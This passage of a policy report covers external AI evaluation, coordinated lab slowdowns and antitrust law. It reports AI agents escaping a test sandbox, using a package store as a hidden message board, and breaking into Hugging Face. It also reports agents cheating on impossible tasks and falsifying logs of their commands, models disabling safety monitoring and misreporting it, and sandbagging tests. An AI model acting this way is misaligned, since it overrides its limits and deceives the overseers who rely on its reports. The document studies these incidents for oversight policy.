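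One way to avoid the problem is to make the test look exactly like ordinary use. OpenAI takes past conversations with GPT-5.5, has Sol write a new final reply to each, and counts the bad ones. In these tests, Sol's reasoning almost never mentioned being graded or monitored. When OpenAI checked the method against GPT-5.5's real record, the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for banned content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. An industry body would need access to a lab's users' private conversations to run this test.

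Elicitation, or drawing out what a model can do, can also be incomplete. OpenAI acknowledges that its results are a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better tools, more computing time or further training could reveal more. A model might also do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. When Apollo gave Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, its accuracy did not drop, which is reassuring, but only for that kind of test.

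Good tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI had chosen 63 hacking challenges because an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved them, and Sol scored 96.7% on them. Such a test can still show that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, but not how much more dangerous the next one is. In biology, Sol and its sister models exceeded OpenAI's warning threshold on three of four tests of laboratory skill. Two of those three may no longer distinguish between newer models, since GPT-5.6 scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on both, a difference OpenAI thinks could be noise.

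A review can easily miss rare behaviour because testers run far fewer sessions than users do. If a model does something seriously harmful in one of every 10,000 sessions, testers who run 1,000 sessions have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the model then handles a million sessions a day after launch, the harmful behaviour will occur about 100 times a day. Monitoring would find the problem quickly, but only after it had harmed people.

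### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another, but they got out through Artifactory, an internal package store from which they could install software.

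Some of the tasks were impossible because the test's designers had not realised that certain flaws could not be exploited. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left notes for one another in Artifactory, and about 1,200 eventually used it as a message board. METR found that roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents used login details that people had accidentally exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

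OpenAI (2026) first said that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it said that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The prototype carried out most of the attack, though one Sol agent reproduced another agent's attack and ran code on a Hugging Face worker. Sol was already available to selected partners and went on general sale two days before the attack began, but the agents in the test ran without the safeguards that customers get.

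Suppose outside reviewers had received Sol 30 days before its public launch, on 9 June. The events in OpenAI's report would have fallen as follows.

| Date | Event | Place in a 30-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | In a training run, an agent tries to get online by attacking Artifactory | 32 days before it starts |
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet through Artifactory; an internal team notices around this time | 14 days before it starts |
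| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory | 17 days in |
| 27 June | A security alert reaches staff, who let the test continue | 18 days in |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised Artifactory offline; hacking tests resume on 7 July | 26 days in |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board and reach the internet again | 29 days in |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 launches | Review ends |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 2 to 4 days after it ends |
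| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents were probably responsible | 11 days after it ends |

A 30-day review would almost certainly not have prevented the break-in. The prototype had no launch date, so its review would never have started. Reviewers of Sol would have tested their own copy on other machines and would not have seen the activity in Artifactory. Counting the 30 days from the release to trusted partners, as the executive order does, would not have helped either, because the review would have run from 27 May, just after agents had reached the internet, to 26 June, the day they gained administrator access.

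The outside testers did find that Sol tended to break rules when a task was impossible. It tried to cheat in 12% of AISI's samples from hacking tests. In one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service with login details and set off a security alert in AISI's systems. METR also reported an unusually high rate of cheating. OpenAI included all of this in the system card on launch day and suggested that the cheating might reflect training to follow instructions and persist with tasks. But nobody connected the tendency with what was happening inside OpenAI.

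Incident reports might have revealed that connection, but only if OpenAI had understood its own incidents. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed or how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

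The break-in also shows a weakness in testing one agent at a time, which would have missed what the agents could do together. According to the system card, GPT-5.6 could not carry out a complete attack on well-defended targets without human help. The events of July are consistent with this, because Sol mostly reused methods and login details that other agents had found. But METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

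Reviewers would also have learned little about the prototype from a good report on Sol. The two models were similar in size, but OpenAI had trained the prototype to be more persistent and to work with other agents. Some of that training took place while the earlier message board was running. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's training also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and that Europe's rules on reporting incidents may not cover the prototype. A reviewer who sees only the finished model can observe its behaviour but cannot trace it to the training that caused it.

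### Earlier reviews, continuous access and secret tests

METR had warned about this kind of danger months earlier. After studying the four labs, it concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make such deployments hard to shut down. In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, Secureainow used the study to argue that Congress should require outside evaluation, because the misbehaviour was happening inside the companies and not in their public products.

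Reviewing models before internal use, as Thomas proposes, would at least have covered the prototype. But it is hard to say when such a review should start. The first attempt to get out through Artifactory came during training, before there was a finished model to review. Labs also produce many experimental versions, and a 30-day wait for each would stop much of their research. Reviewing what an agent is allowed to do would be more practical. A lab could train and study a model freely but would need outside approval before giving hundreds of copies the tools to attack software.

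The tests themselves would still be dangerous if the review came earlier. The agents broke out during an OpenAI safety test, run with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. An industry body would have to run similar tests on several labs' models, and the alert at AISI shows that outside testers have the same problem. Until a body can show that its test environment is secure, sending it more dangerous models earlier could increase the risk.

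Continuous access would have helped more in this case. OpenAI reports that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If an outside team had received those alerts, it could have asked on 27 June why the test was still running. AISI's experiments suggest that the team would also have needed the agents' reasoning traces, because monitors given only Sol's actions were much less reliable.

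It would be a lot of work, however. METR's researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The researchers also found that in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command. These falsifications were all small, but a regulator that relied on the agents' own logs would need a second record that the agents could not alter.

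METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Labs will resist some of this access because it would expose their most valuable secrets, but the request is reasonable for a serious accident. The cause may lie in training, and investigators would not find it by examining a copy of the finished model.

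Held-out tests, which Hassabis wants his body to develop, address a narrower problem. The agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and used it to guess how OpenAI would score them. They also worked out how to generate the hidden data without completing the tasks. Keeping the test secret would have made both harder. But secret tests can still stop being useful. Two of OpenAI's biology tests may no longer be useful, and one of them was a set of questions that OpenAI had never published. Secret tests also take a lot of work to replace. For the other biology test, scientists wrote out 52 laboratory procedures and 156 questions, and 12 more experts took the test to provide a human score. Replacing tests like this every quarter would take up much of the time of a new body's scientific staff.

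All of this supports the argument Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy make in their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the choice of institutional form "was never the hard part". They think a body modelled on FINRA could be a reasonable answer. They worry more that labs currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, and that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. They want the body to certify a lab's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model at a single moment, and to say plainly that its early results are provisional.

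They propose agreements lasting several years that tie a lab's funding to access to its models, including internal ones, so that the lab cannot quietly withdraw either. Institutional form matters more here than they suggest, because a lab can refuse to sign a private agreement or decline to renew it. METR's pilot let any company leave without the public finding out. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest labs to open their records to an assessor at any time. Only a body with legal authority could insist on seeing a prototype that a lab never planned to release.

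## Whether rival companies would keep to an agreed slowdown

A lab that slows down while its rivals carry on falls behind, so it is unlikely to slow for long unless it believes the others are slowing too. Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace of development. By early December they did not appear to have agreed how much to slow down, for how long, or who would check. OpenAI and Anthropic had separately delayed some training. Nobody has yet kept or broken a joint slowdown, so the best evidence comes from the labs' incentives and what each did alone.

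### Four things people call a slowdown

| Act | What it buys | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Time to add safeguards and for defenders to prepare | Anyone can see whether a model is on sale |
| Stopping internal use | Protection from a risky model's actions inside the lab, and slower research on its successor | Usage logs, and evaluators who work inside the company |
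| Halting a training run | A later arrival for the next generation of models | Records of what the lab's chips are doing |
| Capping computing power or automated research | Slower progress on every later model | Chip counts and electricity use for computing; usage logs for research by AI agents |

A company can pause training and still sell or use the models it has already finished. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where it was supposed to run. Sixteen days later, the company released GPT-6 Astra. Within another week, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), it announced that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI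 broke no promise, because a pause in training does not cover finished models.

A big training run is hard to hide from an inspector inside the data centre. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 chips for about a month. It is harder to tell what the chips are working on, because labs train a model further after pretraining, the long first stage, and use other chips to serve customers. When Anthropic announced a delay in pretraining on 30 November, one reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and planned to use the chips for later training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. That safeguard works only if enough staff know the original schedule.

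A cap on total computing avoids this problem because the lab gains nothing by relabelling the work. But the cap restricts labs less as methods improve. If a lab learns to train an equally good model with half the computing, it can train twice as many under the same cap.

Limits on internal use depend on logs, and AI agents can interfere with the systems that produce those logs. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026) describes two incidents in October in which OpenAI's models wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring while helping to repair systems, then misreported what they had done.

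METR's work at Anthropic is the best guide to how much effort a serious check would take. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main benchmark measure gave 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

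These ranges are too wide to enforce a limit on how fast models improve. If an agreement held Anthropic to one and a half times its old pace, the same data could support a finding of full compliance or of a gross breach. The problem may get worse, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Inspectors would do better to limit what goes into the research, such as chips and the number of AI agents at work, than the pace of improvement.

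Secrecy is less of an obstacle to verifying a slowdown than it seems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. But METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. A rival that has agreed to slow down mostly needs to know whether Anthropic is complying, and an inspector can report that without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. The rival would still have to trust the inspector, so the inspector should not need the lab's permission to return.

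### A failed test that pauses everyone

A detailed plan for a joint slowdown already existed before any of this. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set it out in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), and Felstead summarises its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
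3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models and related publications.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

In the earlier example, a model breaks into a simulated company network on day 12 of its review. Under this scheme, the developer would stop work on the model that day. Rivals with similar models would stop as well, even if they had found nothing wrong with their own. All the companies might resume work once their safeguards reliably blocked such an attack.

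The third step makes it easier for a lab to be honest about a dangerous result. Normally the lab would fall behind while it fixed the problem, but under this step its rivals have to wait too. However, a lab that expects a bad result to halt its work has less reason to look hard for one, so outsiders need to run the tests.

Companies would also argue over what counts as "similar". A rival could say its model has a different design or different safeguards, and the only way to settle the matter might be to test that model too.

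A lab and outside reviewers can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even one the lab wrote itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Such a disagreement would be much fiercer if it decided whether several companies had to stop work.

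Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the voluntary version, labs promise nothing and pause only because of public pressure. In the second, the labs sign a contract with one another. Each commissions a third party to run the tests, tells the others when one of its models fails, and pauses until the model meets the safety thresholds.

In the third version, each lab signs its own agreement with the same auditor, who tests every lab's frontier models and tells all the labs when a model fails, so no lab can hide a bad result. SAFA could be the auditor if its founders decided it should test models itself. In the fourth version, the law requires the pause, including for labs that would never sign an agreement. The choice of version also affects whether a pause would be legal under antitrust law, which the next section discusses.

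### The incentives in numbers

The table uses invented scores to show how much the choice of version matters. Suppose two labs must each decide whether to slow down or race without knowing what the other will do. The scores are for one lab, and the other faces the same choices.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 5 | 2 |

Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or slow down. Each lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival slows, racing earns 5 instead of 4, and if the rival races, it earns 2 instead of 0. Both labs therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to AI labs in July 2026 in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had just signed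 a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

Anthropic had already acted on this reasoning. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, citing its competitors' speed. In June it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. These positions are consistent, since a lab in a prisoner's dilemma should refuse to slow alone and still want a rule that slows everyone. But by dropping its commitments, Anthropic gave its rivals less reason to expect it to slow, which made it riskier for them to slow down.

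The result changes if racing alone is worth only 3. A lab that races alone might cause an accident, provoke harsh regulation or spend billions on abilities that customers do not want. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that a race to build the biggest models is the labs' best sales pitch. If the rival slows with probability p, slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Slowing is at least as good as racing when 4p is at least p + 2, which means p is at least two thirds.

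At this lower payoff, each lab wants to slow if it is confident enough that the other will too. Independent inspectors and public promises might provide that confidence without fines. They would not be enough on their own in the first game, because a lab would do better by racing even if it were certain its rival would slow.

Penalties can change the first game. Suppose a lab that breaks the agreement loses 3 points if inspectors catch it, and they catch half of all breaches. The expected penalty is 1.5, so racing alone is worth 3.5 and racing together is worth 0.5. Slowing now makes sense if the rival is at least 50% likely to slow. If inspectors caught only one breach in five, the expected penalty would be 0.6 and racing would always be the better choice. At that detection rate, the penalty would have to be at least 10 points for slowing to make sense whatever the rival did. SAFA's possible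 sanctions are criticism and expulsion, which look small by comparison.

Fast detection also helps even without a penalty, because the honest lab can start racing again. Suppose inspectors discover a breach one third of the way through the agreed period. The lab that cheated gets 5 for that third and 2 for the rest, an average of 3. The honest lab gets 0 and then 2, an average of about 1.3. Slowing is then the better choice if the rival is at least 40% likely to slow.

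This assumes the honest lab can recover quickly. If AI is speeding up its own development, a lab that cheats for two months may gain a lead that keeps growing, so inspectors would have to catch the cheating within days or weeks.

More labs make agreement harder. If one lab thinks each of four rivals is independently 90% likely to slow, the chance that all four do is 66%, just under the two-thirds threshold. A fifth lab that might cheat can therefore undo an agreement that four labs would have kept.

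### What the leaders endorsed in September

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei called on companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly, and said that progress would still seem fast. White writes in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him of the need to slow down. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities would give researchers time to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as people intend.

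ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described his three-part plan. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops. Then labs in democratic countries would work with their governments on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. Anthropic committed only to the first part, which lets outsiders observe its pace but does not slow it.

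*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the others responded that day. Musk quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators. Hassabis called the direction correct but said "the details need working through". Of these three, only Altman is reported to have made a concrete promise. Nadella supported independent evaluators but put more weight on spreading the benefits of AI widely.

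David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". The dare is a fair test of sincerity only if a lab can slow down alone without losing too much to its rivals. In a prisoner's dilemma it can't, so even a sincere lab would decline and ask for a binding rule. A better test is whether the labs accept the easy steps that would make an agreement possible, starting with outside inspection.

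Anthropic's record on inspection was mixed. White reports that the company chose not to submit its new model Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute, around the time Amodei was calling for evaluators to have much the same access as employees. Two months later, METR published the results of its eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

### What the labs did by December

OpenAI stopped some of its training first, after the Hugging Face attack. Altman said in July that the incident had forced the company to pause. In August, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing both the development and the release of new models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) adds that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around security safeguards and reached the internet. These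 reports may describe several pauses or one long one. All the reported slowdowns followed failures inside OpenAI, so they show that a lab will stop to repair its own systems, but not that it will stop because a rival has found a danger.

OpenAI's leaders expressed different views on slowing down. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote in September that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reports that Altman told staff the company might slow its most advanced work and that he hoped rivals would follow. In October he told them that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind while it waited for everyone to coordinate.

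At that October meeting, Altman described three ways the race could end, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect models above a certain level of ability, the leading labs could merge, or one company could get so far ahead that it could stop all the others from continuing. Altman preferred the international body and rejected the last option. A merger would end the race between the leading labs, but it would also concentrate power in one company and leave out anyone who refused to join.

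On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the delay will continue if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety. Its current products remained on sale.

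This is the clearest case of a lab slowing down without an accident forcing it to. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher that day, though one day's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a delay.

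Anthropic's delay gives rivals little basis for planning their own. Anthropic announced it after it had begun, asked for nothing in return and set its own test for ending it. With a commitment made in advance, like the ones Anthropic dropped in February, rivals would have known when to expect a pause and had a reason to plan one themselves.

Anthropic also began experimenting with a delay on internal use. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable. If it trained such a model every three months, the delay would apply about 15% of the time, and researchers could still use the previous model. Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit. According to Huxiu, Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a broader policy on the speed of AI research.

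On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the labs to agree on those limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. This resembles the pausing scheme, except that the labs would agree on the limits before any of them reached one. Evaluators would need a reliable way to measure intelligence above the human level, and METR already has trouble measuring today's models.

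None of the four companies appears to have announced a cap on its total computing power. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, which could pay for far more computing power. A promise to slow down also means little unless it specifies the pace it is measured against. By METR's estimate, if Anthropic halved its current pace, it would be moving about as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, when people were already calling AI development a race.

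### The lead over Meta, China and open-weight developers

Meta did not join the September endorsements. Some of its employees signed the July petition, but Zuckerberg had already objected to delays of even a month. The other leading labs might accept a small risk that Meta would not slow down, but only while they could still respond if it came close to catching up.

Chinese developers are further behind, though Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them. People disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. Axios reported in July that open-weight models were closing it. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks that Chinese labs have begun to fall behind because American companies have made it harder to train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.

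The American labs' lead over Chinese labs limits how much time they can gain, as Amodei acknowledged in September. If they stopped and Chinese labs did not, a six-month lead would be gone in six months. If they worked at half speed, the lead would last 12 months, but they would make six months of progress in that time, so critical abilities would still be delayed by only six months. By this arithmetic, a lead of six to 12 months allows a delay of at most the same length, but Amodei wants a year or two.

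### Would a slowdown by the leaders help anyway?

Amodei could still get his year or two of delay if a slowdown by the leading labs also slowed their followers. Chinese labs learn from American models, both by distilling them and by seeing which methods work. Suppose American labs halved their speed and this slowed Chinese labs by a quarter. A six-month American lead would then last two years, and critical abilities would arrive one year later than they otherwise would. With a 12-month lead, the delay would be two years. The one-quarter figure is a guess, and the case for slowing down without China depends heavily on it.

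Governments can also try to preserve the lead directly. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei's second essay supports three bills that would restrict China's access to advanced chips. If export controls slowed Chinese labs further, American labs would have more time to spend on safety. But China would be less likely to cooperate on a joint slowdown while the United States was trying to hold it back.

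Even a delay of a few months has some value if researchers use it well, for example by securing model weights, repairing monitoring and studying existing models. The leading companies also reach each new danger first, so their delay gives everyone else more time to prepare. Amodei argues that moving from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could make development much safer.

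A slowdown could also do harm if it put a less careful developer in front. Dearnaley gives the example of a lab that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Such a lab should not stop alone. The reasoning is sound, but every lab could believe it is the careful one, and then none would stop. The example also leaves out the option of slowing down enough to give up part of a lead while staying in front.

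Supporters of a treaty argue that only governments can escape this reasoning, because countries face the same dilemma. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September. China's foreign ministry accused American companies of fearmongering and said China had no plans to slow down.

China does have its own reasons to worry, though. White notes that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party. Amodei lists three kinds of agreement that might follow, from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; an agreement to test models before release; and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Only the speed limit would slow development directly, so the agreements that look achievable would not provide the extra year or two.

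Amodei compares such limits to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Inspectors can count missiles, and could probably count chips and large data centres too. They would find it harder to learn what the chips were used for, and a hostile government is less likely than an American company to let foreign evaluators read its usage logs.

Open-weight models limit what either a treaty or a private agreement can achieve, because people can use modest amounts of computing power to keep improving the copies they already have. A treaty could stop large developers from training and publishing more powerful models, but it would have to come into force before they published one that was too dangerous.

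## Whether competition and constitutional law allow it

Six days after the leaders of four labs endorsed a slower pace of development, four of their subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value of a paid subscription. Any joint slowdown would face the same claim. A body strong enough to enforce a slowdown would also face a constitutional objection, because private companies cannot make binding rules for their rivals unless the government approves the rules.

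### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements, so a lab that slows down entirely on its own does not break it. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times the loss. If a slowdown cost 50 million subscribers $2 a month each for six months, the loss would be $600 million and the labs would owe $1.8 billion.

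If competitors agree to fix prices, divide up customers or cut output, courts normally presume harm and condemn the agreement without considering their reasons (the per se rule). Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harmed competition, and the defendants can answer that it also helped competition, for example by improving the product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

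A joint slowdown is an agreement to produce less or to produce later, which courts normally treat as illegal without examining its actual effect on competition. Felstead notes that courts have made exceptions where they had little experience of an arrangement, or where the product could not exist without some cooperation. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams must agree on rules before they can play each other. The NCAA, which had imposed the limits, still lost. Labs could fairly argue that judges have never seen an AI safety agreement, but the exception for products that require cooperation fits them badly because a lab can sell a chatbot without cooperating with its rivals.

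### The engineers who said competition was dangerous

Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and make buildings unsafe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the prediction was true. Congress had chosen competition, and the Court wrote that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

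This is awkward for the labs, because their main argument for a joint slowdown is that competition makes each of them take less care, and the engineers made the same argument about their own work. The labs would do better to argue that an agreement improves the market. For example, a common test that tells customers which models resist hijacking helps them compare products. The labs could also argue that one catastrophe would destroy demand for everyone's models, though a judge might well see this as the engineers' defence restated in economic terms.

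A catastrophe that killed millions would be far worse than a collapsed bridge, so some judges would look for a way to distinguish the case. But an executive deciding whether to sign an agreement can't count on getting one of those judges.

### Did the leaders agree to anything?

The subscribers must first show that there was an agreement. Their evidence is mostly public: Amodei's essay of 12 September and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis that day. They also cite the July petition by AI company employees (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers don't object if each company slows down on its own, or if the companies lobby for regulation.

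The companies' best precedent is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough to support an antitrust conspiracy claim without facts that suggest an agreement. The September statements set no pace, length or limit, so it is hard to say what the companies would have agreed to.

The subscribers can point to *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and asked each to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had spoken to one another. It was enough that each knew the plan depended on the others and went along with it. The situation is at least similar if a public essay calls on rivals to slow down together, and they say yes and then slow down.

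This creates a problem for later decisions that are lawful on their own. Anthropic says it delayed its pretraining run in November for its own safety reasons, which a lab is allowed to do. If OpenAI announced a matching delay next week, lawyers would ask whether OpenAI was responding to a danger or to Anthropic's delay.

Under a separate law on unfair competition, the FTC can also act against an invitation to collude that no one accepts. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, which had used a conference call with investors to tell its rival how the two could end a price war. So the FTC can act even when a company makes the invitation in public, though asking the government to act is strongly protected.

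### Four acts by three labs

Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic take four steps together, each more restrictive than the last. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that a White House economic official counted "at least five frontier AI labs". If there are exactly five, these three are most of them.

The labs begin by sharing test results. One lab tells the others that its new model broke into a simulated network and explains how. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and Felstead thinks joint testing and incident reports are unlikely to raise serious concerns. The danger is that rivals also learn from a report that an unreleased model is finished, and perhaps when it will launch, and may then compete less hard. The labs could remove dates, prices and customer names, or let a third party pass on only the weakness.

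Next, the labs adopt a common standard for testing and reporting. Companies do this constantly, and it is usually lawful, but it becomes risky when the standard keeps a competitor out. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic pipe, which they said was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court held that the largest of the steel companies could be liable. A 48-hour repair rule that no open-weight developer could meet would risk a similar case, especially if the labs had discussed its effect on those developers by email.

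The third act is a promise not to launch until a shared auditor approves the model. If one lab hires an auditor and decides to obey it, there is little antitrust risk. If all three promise one another to wait, they have agreed on when products may reach the market. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would give them a respectable argument that the rule of reason applies. A short deadline would help, and so would letting any developer use the auditor on equal terms.

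The labs could still lose if they used the auditor's verdict against outsiders. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas heaters complained that an industry association would not approve its product and that gas companies would not supply fuel for unapproved heaters. The Supreme Court said that this, if true, was illegal, and that courts did not need to examine its effects. If the three labs agreed that Google's cloud would refuse to host models that SAFA had not approved, the arrangement would look very similar.

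Suppose the auditor finds on day 12 that one lab's model can break into a network. If only that lab waits, the rule works much like quality control. Under the coordinated pausing schemes described earlier, the other two labs would also stop work on similar models. Felstead sees more legal risk in this, because one company's failure would reduce another's output. He thinks labs that signed a pausing contract directly with one another would face a considerable risk of automatic condemnation.

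Halving training compute for six months is the worst of the four. A training run that would take six months at full compute would be only half finished after those six months, and the rest would take three more months at full compute. Customers of all three labs would get the next generation of models three months late.

The labs could argue that they have not cut output because computing power is an input, not a product, but this argument is weak if the purpose of the cut is to delay better products. An agreement to slow technical progress can be an offence even if the companies keep selling as much as before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled without a trial. The carmakers' aim was much worse than the labs' would be, but *Professional Engineers* makes it hard to use a good aim as a defence.

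OpenAI's charter says that if a safety-conscious rival gets close to building artificial general intelligence, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing. But assisting would require the rival's consent, and doing both might amount to an illegal agreement.

### Five ways to lower the risk

| Route | Sharing results | Common standard | Shared auditor's veto | Halving compute |
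|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and standards statute | Mostly covered | Covers the standards body, not its members | Doubtful | Excluded |
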